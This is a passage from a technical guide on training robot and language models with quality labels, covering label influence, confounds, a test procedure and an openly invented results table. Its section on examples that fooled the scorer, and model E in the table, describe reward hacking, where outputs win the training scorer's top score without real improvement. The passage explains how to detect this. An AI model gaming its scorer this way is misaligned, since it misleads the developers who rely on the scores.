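Even a full instruction can be redundant in this way. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot model trained on camera images alone succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for one that also received instructions. The test scenes resembled the training scenes, so the picture usually showed which task to do. A one-word quality label carries much less information than an instruction and is easier to ignore.

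The label's route into the network also affects how much influence it has. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, trained robots on 100 clean demonstrations of each task and 100 that included deliberate mistakes and retries. A classifier labelled each moment by whether the robot had made progress over the previous 50 frames. The label then went either into the text prompt or directly into every layer of the part of the network that produces movements. The success rates, from 30 attempts each, were:

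| Training on the same demonstrations | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Label in the prompt | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Label fed directly to the movement layers | 90.0% | 56.7% |

The differences between no label and the direct label are large, even for so few attempts. The direct label's advantage over the prompt is less certain, at 27 successes to 21 on one task and 17 to 12 on the other.

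Wang and colleagues also measure how consistently a label changes the network's prediction. They hold the camera image, the noise and everything else fixed, change only the label, and record how far the prediction moves from its average over all the labels. They repeat this for many images and compute

B / (B + W)

where B measures how far apart the average movements for different labels are, and W how much the movements for the same label vary between images. A value near 0 means that the network ignores the label or responds to it erratically, and a value near 1 means that each label has its own consistent effect. For pictures or text, a low value is weaker evidence of a fault, because improving a portrait may require different changes from improving a landscape.

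For a language model, a simpler check is to compare the probability of new, highly rated texts after the correct label, the wrong label and no label. If the three probabilities are the same, the label does not affect the model's predictions. The developer can then train a small classifier to predict the rating from the text. If the classifier succeeds, the generative model is not using available information, and guidance, more training or a separate input for the score may help. If the classifier fails, the scores may have little to do with anything visible in the text, and the developer should improve them before trying these remedies.

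### Labels that stand for something else

A label can strongly affect outputs without tracking quality. If highly rated answers are usually long, formal or from one website, the network can reduce its loss by associating the label with that trait. MIRO's aesthetics-only model and the glossy look that illustrators complained about are examples from image generation. The sign of this failure is that outputs with the top label all share a trait nobody asked for.

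A developer can test for this before training by predicting the label from length, source and date alone. If those traits predict the label nearly as well as the full text does, the label mostly describes them. The remedies are to score items against others of the same kind, give the source its own field, and split a mixed score into parts. Physical Intelligence takes the last approach in π0.7, the successor to π∗0.6, by labelling speed separately from quality. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company reports that this one general model matches the specialised versions of π∗0.6 on laundry, espresso and box tasks.

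Rules that override the score can create such a confound. Kripner and Straka marked every moment of every demonstration as positive, whatever its advantage, and Amin and colleagues did the same with human corrections. "Positive" may therefore partly mean "moves like the demonstrator", and demonstrators don't always move in the best way.

### Examples that fooled the scorer

Conditional training can lead to reward hacking when bad answers receive the top label, and making that label more selective can worsen the problem. Suppose a collection of a million answers includes 1,000 bad ones that use a trick to get very high scores. If the top label covers a tenth of the collection, the bad answers make up 1 per cent of the answers with that label, and an ideal model given that label produces them at the same rate. If the label covers a hundredth of the collection, they make up 10 per cent. If it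 covers a thousandth, every answer with the label could be bad.

Conditioning on the top score can make answers that wrongly received it at most 1/p(label) times as common as in the data, unless repeated rounds, guidance or best-of-n selection push them past that limit. But it gives the model no way to distinguish deserved top scores from mistaken ones. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a robotics contest, likewise describes the positive examples as mostly good with some bad ones.

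The sign of failure is that the model's outputs get higher scores from the scorer that supplied the labels, but other evaluators see no improvement. The easiest precaution is to read a random sample of the examples with the top label before training. If the scorer overrated 2 per cent of them, a sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The developer can then correct the scorer, or give the top label only to examples that two different scorers both rate highly.

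### A test procedure

A developer should choose the label and guidance weight on one set of prompts and run the following tests on another.

1. Plot the requested score against the obtained score. For each label, generate several hundred outputs and compare their average score with that of the training examples that carry the label. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows a typical curve for agents, in which the obtained return follows the requested one up to about the best in the data and then drops sharply. A flat line means that the label does nothing.
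2. Score the same outputs with a judge that had no part in the labelling, preferably one built from different data. If both judges learned from the same ratings, they may share the same mistakes.
3. Ask people to compare outputs made with the top label and with no label, in random order and without knowing which is which. Several hundred comparisons may be necessary to detect a small preference.
4. Compare with models that had no useful labels. One should train on the same data without labels. Another should train with the labels shuffled at random among the examples, which keeps their wording, position and frequency but removes their connection with quality. Shuffling only within each source keeps the connection between label and source, so any benefit that remains comes from the source.
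5. Measure variety by generating several outputs for each prompt and counting how often they differ in wording, subject or composition.

Changing the label given to a trained model is a useful early test that takes less compute than training another model. In *RePO-VLA* (2026), a robot folded a towel successfully in 22 of 30 attempts when asked for a high value and in 14 of 30 when asked for zero. This suggests the label has some effect, but the model in the chess experiment passed a similar test and still showed no gain over plain imitation.

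Models being compared also have to be at the same stage of training. Kripner and Straka got 49 and 60 per cent from two models with the same data and number of updates, because only one had its learning rate gradually reduced at the end of training. A developer who compared a finished labelled model with an unfinished unlabelled one could easily mistake that difference for an effect of the labels. Repeating the training with another random seed shows how much results vary by chance.

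### An invented set of results

This table gives invented results for seven imaginary language models. With no label, each model averages 5.5 out of 10 from the scorer used in training. The columns for "low", "high" and shuffled labels use the same scorer. The independent judge's gain and people's preferences compare the "high" label with no label, and variety is set to 100 with no label.

| Model | "low" | "high" | "high", shuffled labels | Independent judge's gain | People preferring "high" | The same, at equal length | Variety |
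|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 7.2 | 5.5 | +1.3 | 68% | 66% | 95 |
| B | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 100 |
| C | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | +0.8 | 61% | 60% | 97 |
| D | 4.3 | 7.1 | 5.5 | +1.0 | 64% | 51% | 90 |
| E | 4.0 | 7.9 | 5.5 | −0.1 | 46% | 47% | 80 |
| F | 4.2 | 7.6 | 5.5 | +1.5 | 67% | 65% | 35 |
| G | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.5 | −0.8 | 37% | 38% | 92 |

If each average comes from 500 outputs whose scores have a standard deviation of 2, its standard error is about 0.1. With 400 human comparisons, the standard error of a percentage near 50 is 2.5 percentage points.

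Model B ignores its label, since its outputs score practically the same whether the request is for "low" or "high". Model C improves with any label, even "low" or one assigned at random. Its gain comes from having a prefix or from some other side effect of the format, so the developer could skip scoring the data.

In model D, the "high" label mostly makes answers longer. People prefer the labelled answers, but not when they compare answers of equal length. Matching lengths can also hide a real improvement, because an answer can be better for saying more, so somebody should read the longer answers before dismissing the gain.

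Model E has the highest score from the training scorer, but its score from the independent judge shows no improvement and people show no clear preference for it. This fits the pattern of reward hacking. The next step is to read the examples in the top bin and look for whatever the scorer overrated.

Model F's answers are better but have lost most of their variety, perhaps because the guidance weight is too high. The lost variety may not matter to someone who needs one good answer to each question, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wants twenty ideas for a story.

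Model G does worse with "high" than with no label. The top label may have too few examples. If so, asking for the level below should help. If the model is an agent or talks with users, some examples may have earned the top label through luck, and labels based on advantage or average returns would be worth trying.

Model A passes every test in the table. The developer still has to compare it with a model trained on the same data without labels and with one trained only on the best examples, because a model trained with labels can produce better output with a label than without one and still not beat either of those models.
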